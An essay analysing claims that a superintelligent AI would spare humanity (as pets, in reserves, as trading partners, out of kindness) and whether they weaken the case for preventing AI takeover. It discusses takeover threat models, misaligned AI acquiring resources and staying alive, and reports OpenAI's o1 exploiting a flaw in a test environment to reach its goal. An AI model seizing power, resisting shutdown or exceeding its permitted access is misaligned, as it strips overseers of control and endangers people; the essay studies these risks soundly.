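# Claims that superintelligent AI would keep humans around, and their effect on how seriously AI risk is taken

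## What is being claimed when someone says AI would keep humans around

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Companies including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have made it a goal, and researchers have argued for decades about what would happen to people if they lost control of such a system. Some people argue that humans would survive because the machines would keep them as pets or in a reserve, trade with them, or leave Earth for somewhere better. Some who make these arguments conclude that AI is less dangerous than others warn. Judging that conclusion requires a few terms that everyday discussion of AI tends to blur.

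A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system the wrong goal, or they may give it the right one but it may learn a different goal that produces the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour after release. Whatever its final goal, a capable system has reason to gather resources and keep itself running, because both help with nearly anything. Thompson's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore seeks zinc, which people own.

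An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI seizes effectively all power, against the will of humans. It can end in extinction, where no human is left alive, or in disempowerment, where humans are alive but have permanently lost control over their future, though many people treat takeover as a synonym for extinction. Disempowered humanity could be a few thousand people in an enclosure or eight billion comfortable people under a machine government they could never remove. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, so survival alone does not rule it out.

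A survival claim is the claim that a superintelligence outside human control would keep humans alive. It is about extinction, and someone who makes it has usually granted, knowingly or not, that humans would no longer be in charge.

### Five reasons for expecting humans to survive

The best-known version of the claim is that AI would keep humans as pets. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, presented this as a friendly prospect at a technology conference in Austin in June 2015. Snyder (2015), in *Apple’s co-founder*, reported that the thought of machines in charge had once scared Wozniak but now comforted him. He said that hundreds of years from now, machines would be clever enough to know that "they have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature", and that they would help people because people were the "gods originally". ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* reported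 that he also said smarter machines would realise they need us, and that he had started feeding his dog filet steak on the principle of do unto others. Wozniak's reasons for expecting kindness from machines were conservation, gratitude and need, and did not include fondness, the usual reason people keep dogs.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, made the same comparison in December 2025 when he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Son forecast that AI would become 10,000 times smarter than people, and that people would be to AI as goldfish are to people. He said that people try to make their pets happy and that superintelligence does not eat protein, adding, "They don't need to eat us - don't worry." Lee laughed and answered that he was now a bit concerned. Son's argument rules out hunger as a motive for killing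 people, but it does not address the motives that worry researchers, such as a use for the land and energy people depend on.

When Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious" one, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". According to *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023), he thought people were more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

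Musk made the case at more length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel remarked that humans try to understand the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. He argued that killing off humanity would gain an AI a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, but lose it all the information in what humans would have done. Patel asked why the AI would not prefer to turn us into something more interesting. Musk returned to his comparison with rocks and added that a curious mind should value variety as well as quantity. He described all of this as a matter of probabilities that depended on whether xAI's model, Grok, kept to the company's mission of understanding the universe. He also thought it foolish to assume that humans could keep control over something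 vastly more intelligent.

Other people expect humans to survive because Earth is small and the solar system has room for both humans and superintelligent AI. The argument is common among accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and are best known as "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered one such tweet in a 2024 thread that MIRI later republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. By Yudkowsky's account, the tweet's writer rejected the idea that anyone could align a superintelligence and argued only from size, saying that there is so much matter and energy elsewhere that the machines will have no use for ours.

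The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had made a similar argument in April 2017, in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. He said the new machines would spread into space because most resources lie outside Earth's thin biosphere. He was not worried and believed that nobody else had reason to worry. Part of his comfort had little to do with human survival, though, because he also took delight in the universe moving toward higher complexity, a process in which humans are at most a stage.

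In *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* (September 2026), the essayist Oliver Kornetzke asked why a machine able to overpower humanity would bother to fight "8+ billion territorial primates" for a single planet when there are so many lifeless ones. Kornetzke argued that a reader who imagines a superintelligence inventing ways to escape containment and defeat governments has to allow that it might also invent ways to avoid conflict with humans, perhaps through undiscovered physics. This is a fair objection to treating extermination as certain, but it gives no reason to think the peaceful invention is more likely than the violent one.

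Economists and legal scholars have made the most careful survival claims, which concern trade. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence gives human welfare no weight. He argues that humans get the worst outcome only if three conditions all hold: they cannot punish the AI for theft, they cannot flee to a rival AI, and the AI takes no interest in the future. If any of the three fails, the AI does better by leaving people something and letting them keep producing. The essayist Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, proposes letting AIs own property. AIs with assets would then hesitate to seize human wealth, since each would have to wonder whether its own would be seized next. Assadi concedes that this works only if there are many AIs that develop gradually. A single system that could kill everyone unaided would have no practical reason to hold back.

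In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein ask lawmakers to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that many small, profitable exchanges make peace the better strategy for both sides. They add that such rights are "not a panacea". Popular versions of the trade claim leave out these conditions and rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a weaker party can still gain by trading with a stronger one.

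In the warmest version of the claim, machines love people as parents love their children. Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, expects them to want humans to share in the abundance they create, according to a webcast page from the property-finance company Walker & Dunlop. He thinks people need only show the machines that they care about ethical things. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, is the most eminent person associated with the idea of parental care, but he presented it as a goal for developers, not a forecast. Fortune (2025) reported that he told a Las Vegas conference that August that any smart AI will quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so developers should build in something like a mother's care for her baby. If they fail, Hinton's premises lead toward an AI takeover.

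### The same picture as a warning and as a comfort

In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as warning that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," the quotation ends, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky was describing a good outcome for humans after a disastrous loss of control.

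Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he foresaw a time when humans would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he was "rooting for the machines". In August 2026 an editor put "a warning about superintelligent AI" in the headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*. In the article itself, the journalist Keumars Afifi-Sabet explained the same sentence as a vision of companionship, mutual love and respect, though Shannon stated neither interpretation in it.

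Musk has used comparisons with animals both to warn about superintelligent AI and to reassure people about it. In 2015 he warned that superintelligent robots would treat humans like "pet Labradors", a remark Snyder reported in the same article as Wozniak's. In 2018, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that Homo sapiens became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into a very small habitat, which is why so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. By February 2026 he was using chimpanzees as an example of human restraint, pointing to protected zones that are the same small habitats he had described in 2018.

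Opponents of superintelligence still use animals as a warning. In October 2026, Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* quoted Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, on a future in which AI treats humans "like we treat any other animal" and, without hating them, takes what they need to live. The group's writer, Lindsey Soffes, went further and suggested that human farming might be more frightening than extinction. People keep far more broiler chickens than dogs, so an AI that kept humans around would not necessarily treat them well.

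The prospect of living as an AI's pet can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Wozniak said he had got over the fear "that we'd be replaced by computers", and a well-fed dog's life looks good compared with replacement. Minsky compared the same life with human control, which makes it look like a defeat. So when someone offers the pet image as comfort, it helps to ask what they are comparing it with, because the image alone doesn't show whether a takeover would be tolerable.

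### The reassuring argument in four steps

Written out, the case for worrying less runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence outside human control would spare us.
2. Life as the spared would be acceptable.
3. So a takeover would cost humanity little.
4. So prevention, meaning work to stop a takeover from happening, matters less.

Few people state all four steps. More often, a speaker says something close to step 1 and then concludes step 4. Son did this at the meeting with Lee, where, according to Tiger Brokers' *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration*, he called superintelligence inevitable and urged people to move beyond attempts to control or regulate AI. Musk came close to doing the same in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He still saw some risk from AI and robots, and thought humans were unlikely to be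 in control in ten years. But he thought people would probably be wrong to use a stop button if they had one, since he considered abundance for everyone the likeliest result.

Musk also said that he could not stop AI if he wanted to. That is an inevitability claim, the claim that nobody can prevent a takeover or the loss of human control. It is separate from the four steps, which are meant to show that prevention is unnecessary. Evidence against one argument is not evidence against the other, so a listener who hears both should assess them separately.

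The five kinds of survival claim support the four steps very unevenly.

| Survival claim | Step it supports | What it leaves unargued |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | Step 1, and in Wozniak's telling step 2 | Why a machine would want pets, how many it would want, and whether good treatment would last |
| Reserve kept out of curiosity | Step 1 | How much room humans would get, and whether an interested observer would also be a kind one |
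| Solar system big enough for both | Step 1 | Why a machine that can use both space and Earth would leave Earth alone |
| Trading partners | Step 1 | Whether humans would keep anything worth buying, and on what terms they would live |
| Parental love | Steps 1 and 2 | How developers would produce such love, and whether it would ever let humans decide for themselves |

Step 2 gets little support anywhere. Curiosity is a weak basis for it because an AI could find humans interesting and still mistreat them. Shin recalled the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer destroys humanity but keeps five survivors to torture for its own entertainment. Thompson defends step 1 most rigorously, but he acknowledges that human welfare worsens from each of his scenarios to the next. In one, people are trapped under a single AI that rules as a "rational autocrat" and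 takes part of everything they make. In another, humans hold out for payment by threatening to produce only enough for subsistence.

Kornetzke lists things a threatened superintelligence might do instead of killing everyone: negotiate, manipulate us, deter us, isolate itself, make itself indispensable or make itself impossible to control. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that it would therefore exterminate us. But manipulation by a machine that has made itself impossible to control is disempowerment, so in much of the list Kornetzke defends step 1 but concedes step 2.

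Nobody in this group argues for step 3 directly. Schmidhuber comes closest by welcoming what the machines will do with the galaxy, but that is a judgement about the worth of humanity's successors. Someone could fully agree with it and still think that humans had lost a great deal.

The more careful survival claims don't support step 4, because they make survival depend on what people do before a superintelligence arrives. Hinton's maternal AI will exist only if developers work out how to build it. Assadi's cautious property owners and the contracting AIs of Salib and Goldstein need legislatures to change the law first. Musk's curious Grok needs xAI to give it the right values, and those values have to last. Anyone persuaded by these arguments should want more of that work, done sooner, and much of it is what safety researchers already mean by prevention. Step 4 needs a claim that humans will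 be spared whatever anyone does, such as Wozniak's or the one about the size of the solar system.

Not everyone who makes a survival claim is making the full argument. Kornetzke shares the concern about superintelligence and writes that it deserves to be taken seriously. Thompson concludes only that catastrophe is "not a foregone conclusion". Both are arguing with people who treat doom as certain, so accusing either of dismissing the danger would misrepresent them.

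### Switching between reasons

Yudkowsky's 2024 thread addressed only the inference that Earth would be safe because the solar system is big. It compared the sunlight that falls on Earth with $77 out of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which Arnault will not give to a stranger who asks for it. In an addendum, Yudkowsky said people had responded that it did not matter whether superintelligences would give up sunlight for no reason, because "they'll love us like parents!" If he had begun by arguing that superintelligences will not love us like parents, he wrote, somebody would have asked why that matters when the solar system is so large. By the third refutation, the discussion has returned to the first argument without anyone conceding anything.

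His remedy is to care whether each step of an argument is valid, regardless of whether one likes the conclusion. In conversation, this means asking someone who moves from one reason to another whether they still hold the first.

The complaint is partly unfair. The replies to a popular thread come from many people, who can disagree with each other without any of them being inconsistent. The second half of the circle was also Yudkowsky's guess at what somebody would have said. More seriously, a person can be right to feel safer for having several reasons, even if none of them is decisive. Kornetzke's essay openly offers several such reasons, so refuting one does not refute the essay. They are the empty solar system, the mutual benefit that plants and fungi get from exchanging nutrients, and the biosphere as a library that took four billion years to write.

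Arithmetic supports the reply, since several weak reasons can together make a fairly strong case. Suppose there are five reasons a superintelligence might spare humans, and each has a 20% chance of being both true and sufficient on its own. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The figures are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the reasons are independent. The arguments from pets, reserves and parental love all require a superintelligence that likes humans at least a little, or is interested in them in particular. Yudkowsky argues that the solar-system claim requires this too, since leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up a little energy, and only a mind that wanted something on Earth would do that. If those four reasons either all hold or all fail, the chance that any of them holds is 20%. Trade can count separately,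 because Thompson's superintelligence cares nothing for people. Two independent chances of 20% give a 36% chance that at least one holds. Someone who wants the higher number has to show that the reasons do not share a premise, and people who move quickly from one reason to the next rarely do that.

Adding up the reasons also helps only with step 1, because each reason implies a different kind of life for humans. A trading partner has to keep working, an animal in a reserve has to stay inside it, and a species that the machines have merely overlooked gets no help from them. It is fair to pool all five reasons to estimate the chance that humans survive, but the chance that they survive as well-loved children is still only the chance of parental love.

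## Checking whether sparing humanity would be cheap enough to happen

The claims about the big solar system, pets and reserves all rely on the idea that sparing humanity would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. So does a more careful claim, which researchers have debated since 2023, that an AI trained on human writing might end up slightly kind, and that slight kindness would be enough. These claims are mostly right about the resources, but their weak point is the conclusion that a superintelligence would therefore spare humanity.

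### The $77 calculation

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible would collect it from the Sun. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch most of its light. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth dark.

In the 2024 thread that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky calculated what fraction of the Sun's light a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The fraction of sunlight that hits Earth is the area of Earth's disc, πR², divided by the area of a sphere with radius d, 4πd². This equals (R/2d)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is one part in 2.2 billion. The comparison with $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion comes from this fraction.

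Yudkowsky argues that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but that his wealth explains very little about whether he wants to. His being able to spare the money is therefore little reason for optimism. If he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to buy.

An AI spares Earth if it values Earth more than whatever else it could do with the sunlight it would have to give up. The less sunlight that is, the more easily an AI that values Earth a little will meet this condition, but an AI that doesn't value Earth at all won't give up any sunlight it could use.

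In the LessWrong comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, readers objected to the choice of Arnault as the example billionaire. One pointed out that he has given eight-figure sums to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another put the total at around $100 million, which is roughly 0.1% of his wealth and about a cent for each person on Earth. A third noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, and that most people grant such a request more readily than a request for a gift.

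These are good objections to the analogy, but they depend on how people like Arnault think. People distinguish between taking from someone and not giving to them because they care about that person. An AI without that concern would have no reason to make the distinction.

### Why the real price is higher

Sparing Earth would mean giving up at least the sunlight that lands on it. A swarm of collectors that lets this light through would probably lose more, because Earth moves. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calculated the loss for collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. A gap that stays in one place has to run along Earth's whole orbit, as a band about 0.005 degrees wide. That band takes up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, which is one part in 25,000, not about one hundred-thousandth as Drescher's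 text says. Scaled to Arnault's wealth, that is $6.8 million, nearly 90,000 times the original figure.

Drescher also describes a design that loses less sunlight, in which each collector has an engine and moves aside as Earth passes. Only the spot directly between the Sun and Earth stays open, so the loss falls back to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The light saved has to be worth more than the engines and sensors that every collector needs.

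Both of these figures are for a point-sized Sun. The real Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, so a collector in front of any part of its disc dims Earth a little. At Mercury's distance, a gap that leaves the whole disc visible has to be about 860,000 kilometres wide. The fixed band then covers about 0.7% of the sphere, and the moving spot about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of it. More distant collectors could recover some of that loss, since most of the light that passes through the gap misses Earth.

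Collectors also cannot stay out of the fixed band through choice of orbit alone, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit. They would need another force to hold them outside the band, such as the pressure of sunlight on very thin sails. Steering or careful timing looks more practical.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
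|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Moving gap that shows the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Fixed band, with the Sun as a point (Drescher) | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $6.8 million |
| Fixed band that shows the whole Sun | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The swarm would also warm Earth with its waste heat. In the design Drescher uses, collectors turn a third of the light into useful work and lose the rest as heat. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, plus infrared up to two-thirds as strong from the surrounding swarm. The simplest estimate of the resulting warming is more than 30 °C. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) similarly found that a sphere made of solar cells could let life persist only if it extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then it would heat the planet. The mildest version in the study, at 2.13 times Earth's distance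 from the Sun, would capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C.

The higher price does not affect Yudkowsky's conclusion. It matters only for an AI with a faint wish to spare Earth, since an AI with no such wish would not pay even $77 and one with a strong wish would pay $1.3 billion. The correction also weakens the idea that Earth might survive because the machines overlook it. Drescher notes that collectors fail and drift, so even a swarm built to spare Earth would gradually block its light, and Earth would stay habitable only if something kept maintaining the gap.

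Keeping humans alive would take much less of the Sun's energy than keeping Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky's thread uses this figure to show that an AI that cared about humans would not need a large solar system to look after them. It is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and the same share of Arnault's wealth would be about a thirtieth of a cent. If food and shelter took a thousand times as much energy, the equivalent would be 35 cents. An AI could therefore keep every living person in enclosures and still take Earth apart.

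### Would it want all the light?

The sunlight argument assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all of the Sun's output, though it might stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption and defends it on commercial grounds. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for that rewards systems that keep trying.

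His example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a 2024 security test, the software that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a separate flaw in the test environment, started the software itself and had it print the answer. This is decent evidence that training produces persistence on a task. It is weaker evidence that training produces a drive to acquire energy, since a system can be persistent on a task that has an end.

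The thread also gives a more technical reason. An AI that only wants "enough" might still build assistants that want more, because that is an easy way to get enough. And an AI with a hundred strange goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance with a little more energy.

The premise can hold even if most AIs have limited ambitions. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that if several AIs hold power and only some want rapid industrial growth, the growth happens anyway unless the others negotiate limits with them or fight them. If one superintelligence held all the power and its goals could be fully met with limited resources, Earth could keep its sunlight. That would be luck, and nobody has proposed a way to make it likely.

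### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them. Living things contain energy, and he says the AI would harvest it as long as the biosphere yielded more than it took to collect. The Sun has far more energy, but the AI could harvest both. Even if the AI had no use for human bodies, taking the Sun's energy would kill people because the biosphere would freeze.

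Soares gives another reason that does not depend on energy. People who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to kill everyone than to monitor clever antagonists forever.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but he thought that slowing it enough to keep Earth liveable would mean a delay closer to a month than a year. He added that a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself nearly immune to human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter said that providing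 several superintelligent guards for every human would not take much more than feeding the humans.

If the gain from killing people is that small, even a tiny preference about them outweighs it. So Christiano thought Soares had skipped the central question of whether an AI would care about humans a little, positively or negatively. People spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many odd goals. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on respecting gods they do not believe in.

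Christiano still considered an AI takeover reasonably likely to kill billions, for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, since a few days' advantage could decide the winner. A fairly weak AI might have to kill people to take over. Or an AI might want something that conflicted with human life, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

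Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI that does not care about humans at all, and that the case for expecting such an AI was made elsewhere. He added that he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo. Both men think a wholly indifferent AI would kill people, though Christiano considers total indifference the less likely danger. If Christiano's numbers are roughly right, an AI that cared about humans even a billionth as much as about everything else might let them live, provided its caring took the right form.

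### Could training leave a little kindness?

Christiano and Soares continued the argument in the comments on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano defined an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weak agents get what they want. He estimated that humanity's kindness is well above a millionth by that measure. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he thought it strange to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

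He also gave reasons to expect kindness from AI in particular. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and reward the systems for treating people well. Kindness emerged in humans without any deliberate effort to produce it. Very small amounts of kindness use so little of an AI's resources that training puts almost no pressure on the AI to lose them.

Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that human kindness depends on a long list of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought that ten separate causes made kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have their own lists. He accepted one argument for a difference between humans and AI. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly dumb and then largely stopped, whereas developers keep training AI as it gets smarter. An AI that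 trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would lose it.

Soares doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understand friendship. He suspected that people who met young aliens would teach them friendship before granting their wishes. An AI with a faint concern for humans might likewise improve them until no human would recognise the result. Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone who turns out to hate the help, they try something else. He thought that respect for autonomy is a common part of kindness.

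Two other commenters raised harder problems. One hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without them. An AI could likewise wish people well without wanting to keep them around. The second commenter asked why an AI that had absorbed a trillionth of human kindness would not also have absorbed a trillionth of human cruelty, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. The commenter thought being killed might be better than finding out what an AI with both would do.

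Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want, and argued only that complete indifference is not the obvious default. This is a reasonable argument for thinking survival somewhat more likely than Yudkowsky suggests. But it is comforting only if an AI would acquire kindness without the other small human motives, and the argument from imitation gives no reason to expect that.

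### Apples and peaches

Greenblatt gives the most specific estimates of the resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity. The universe's expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so an AI that plans to settle as many as possible loses a few whenever it waits. He estimates that keeping humans physically alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Preserving Earth would take more than keeping people in shelters, but probably still under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading, might take about a trillionth.

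These are fractions of many galaxies, so even the gap in a Dyson swarm that gives up the most sunlight is negligible by comparison. If an AI counted only the Sun's output as its wealth and set aside a billionth of it for humans, it could easily provide the shelters, but a moving gap that showed the whole Sun would take 14,000 times that amount.

In the comments, a critic objected that a billionth of the reachable universe is still an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches when the prices are equal, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The critic thought an AI's slight concern for humans would likewise lose to some better use of the galaxy.

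Both descriptions of caring are coherent, and a little mathematics shows how they differ. Suppose an AI gets less from each extra unit of resources it spends on any goal. A standard way to write this is w·log(x) + (1 − w)·log(y), where x is what it spends on humans, y is what it spends on everything else, and w is the weight it gives to humans. The best plan is to spend a share w of its resources on humans. If w is one billionth, humans get a billionth of the AI's resources and survive.

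If every extra unit is worth as much to the AI as the one before, the AI compares Earth directly with whatever it would give up to spare it. If that is a galaxy, humans survive only if the AI values them more than a galaxy full of its favourite thing, which few people would call caring slightly.

Greenblatt replied that he had not assumed diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, which he distinguished from a slight preference. He thought this willingness was natural because people have it. Even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this fits humans, whose competing drives each get a share of resources, much better than it fits an AI trained by reward. One of them added that even an AI that did divide its resources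 this way might have an enormous number of small concerns, and the galaxies it lost by waiting could outweigh everything it meant to set aside for people.

Part of the disagreement is over what "slight caring" means. If it means caring enough to give up the resources needed to spare humanity, then slight caring is enough by definition, and the open question is how often training produces it. Greenblatt later estimated about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on human survival. Another participant in the discussion thought that no more than about 25% was defensible, and personally gave a much lower estimate. Neither estimate is based on measurement.

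Asking an AI whether it would like humans to live can't settle the question, because both kinds of AI would say yes. They differ only when keeping humans alive means giving up something they want more, and no present system has faced that choice with a galaxy at stake. The critic also pointed out that a long plan contains many decisions, and a weak preference can be outweighed at any of them. An AI with a 99% chance of sparing humanity at each of 100 independent steps would spare it at every step only 37% of the time.

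Greenblatt lists ways in which an AI willing to use resources to spare humans might still not do so. An impatient AI loses much more from a month's delay. Several AIs in a race to expand might each find that sparing humans means losing the race. An AI might also never get round to it, as people and organisations rarely get round to very minor goals that take very few resources. He gave such failures about a 20% chance. His estimates of how many people would die after a takeover combine these failures with other causes of death, and bear on the separate question of how much risk remains.

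### What people do with the animals they keep

Claims that AI would keep humans as pets or in reserves at least include a motive for keeping them, which the solar-system argument lacks. They treat human behaviour towards animals as evidence of how a superior mind treats an inferior one, but humans' long record with animals is mixed.

The animals that come to mind as examples, such as dogs, cats and pandas, are ones that people decided to keep. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions in North America, and although nobody hated them, people hunted them and cleared their forests until the last one died in 1914. People keep only a small fraction of animal species as pets, so a species picked at random is unlikely to become one.

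Most of the animals that people keep in large numbers are kept because they are useful. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Soares uses horses to make this point, and grants that many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. He argues that cows remain numerous because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something people would rather have. Whether humans could stay useful enough for a superintelligence to keep them is a question about trade.

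Affection also keeps animals alive, but it changes them. Dogs descend from wolves, and there are now hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a few hundred thousand wolves. People bred dogs for looks, obedience and company, and pushed wolves out of most of their range. Similarly, an AI that liked something about humans might prefer a version of them that had more of it. Soares calls the likely result a facsimile of humanity and does not count it as survival. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that an AI might satisfy its fondness for humans with a substitute that takes fewer resources, as a plush toy can stand in for a pet.

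Owners also decide what a pet eats, where it goes and when a vet ends its life, and in the United States they have most pet dogs and cats sterilised. Many owners are devoted, and their animals may live well, but people kept this way would still be disempowered. One commenter on the sunlight thread said that human agency would no longer affect the course of civilisation if people were pets, and another replied that it would no longer affect their own lives either. A third thought that a happy pet was better off than a corpse, much the same comparison that comforted Wozniak.

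Musk's example of protected zones for chimpanzees fits the same pattern. At most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees remain, and people keep taking their forest for farms, timber and mines. A reserve lasts only as long as its owners prefer it to other uses of the land, and the chimpanzees have no say in that decision.

An AI could keep the human species alive in a zoo for millennia and still let almost everyone die, because a small group can carry most of a species' genetic variety. A random group of N individuals holds on average 1 − 1/(2N) of the population's heterozygosity, a measure of how often two copies of a gene differ. Fifty people would carry 99% of humanity's, and 500 people, or one in every 16 million alive today, would carry 99.9%. Some rare variants would be lost, though, and a small group would lose more variation with each generation.

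A good reply is that zoos are small because money and space are short, and a superintelligence would be short of neither. If keeping all eight billion people took a smaller share of its resources than 35 cents is of Arnault's wealth, it would have no need to keep only a few. The number of survivors would then depend on what the AI wanted humans for. One that wanted company or a sample for research would need a few thousand at most. Musk's curious AI wants to learn what humans would do, and might learn it from uploads, which many people would regard as death. Only an AI that cared about each living person, including what that person wanted, would have a reason to keep all eight billion, and the way people treat pets and zoo animals doesn't suggest that kind of care.

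## Checking whether a superintelligence would trade with humans

A superintelligence that cared nothing for humans might still leave them alive if it gained more by buying what they make than by getting rid of them. People who expect such trade usually cite comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. The principle is correct, but it applies only under conditions that probably wouldn't hold with a superintelligence.

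### How the weaker party gains

In the thread that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky explains the arithmetic with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that eat hotdogs in buns. Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania does.

| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hotdogs and 8 on buns, or 26 in total. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hotdogs and 20 on buns, or 50 in total.

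Trade helps because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hotdog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs for one. Both countries are therefore better off if Sylvania trades hotdogs to Freedonia for between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each, even though Sylvania makes hotdogs more slowly.

In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, which leaves each country with 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Trading saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five, compared with each making everything itself.

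### What the arithmetic leaves out

The people who apply this to AI put a superintelligence in Freedonia's place and humanity in Sylvania's. But the result depends on five assumptions:

- Each side can refuse to trade and live on its own.
- Neither side can seize the other's resources.
- Workers go on existing whether or not their pay covers their food.
- Making and enforcing deals costs little.
- Neither side can build itself a cheaper partner.

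All five assumptions roughly hold between two peaceful countries today. Between humans and a superintelligence outside their control, only the one about the cost of deals might well hold.

Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage shows why it matters that each side can be left alone. England needed 220 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and a unit of wine, and Portugal needed 170, so each could get by without the other. The essay *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes what would happen if a dictator of England conquered Portugal. The dictator would still give people the work they were comparatively best at, because that produces the most, but how the Portuguese lived would depend on the dictator's preferences. An AI takeover would put humans in the position of the conquered Portuguese.

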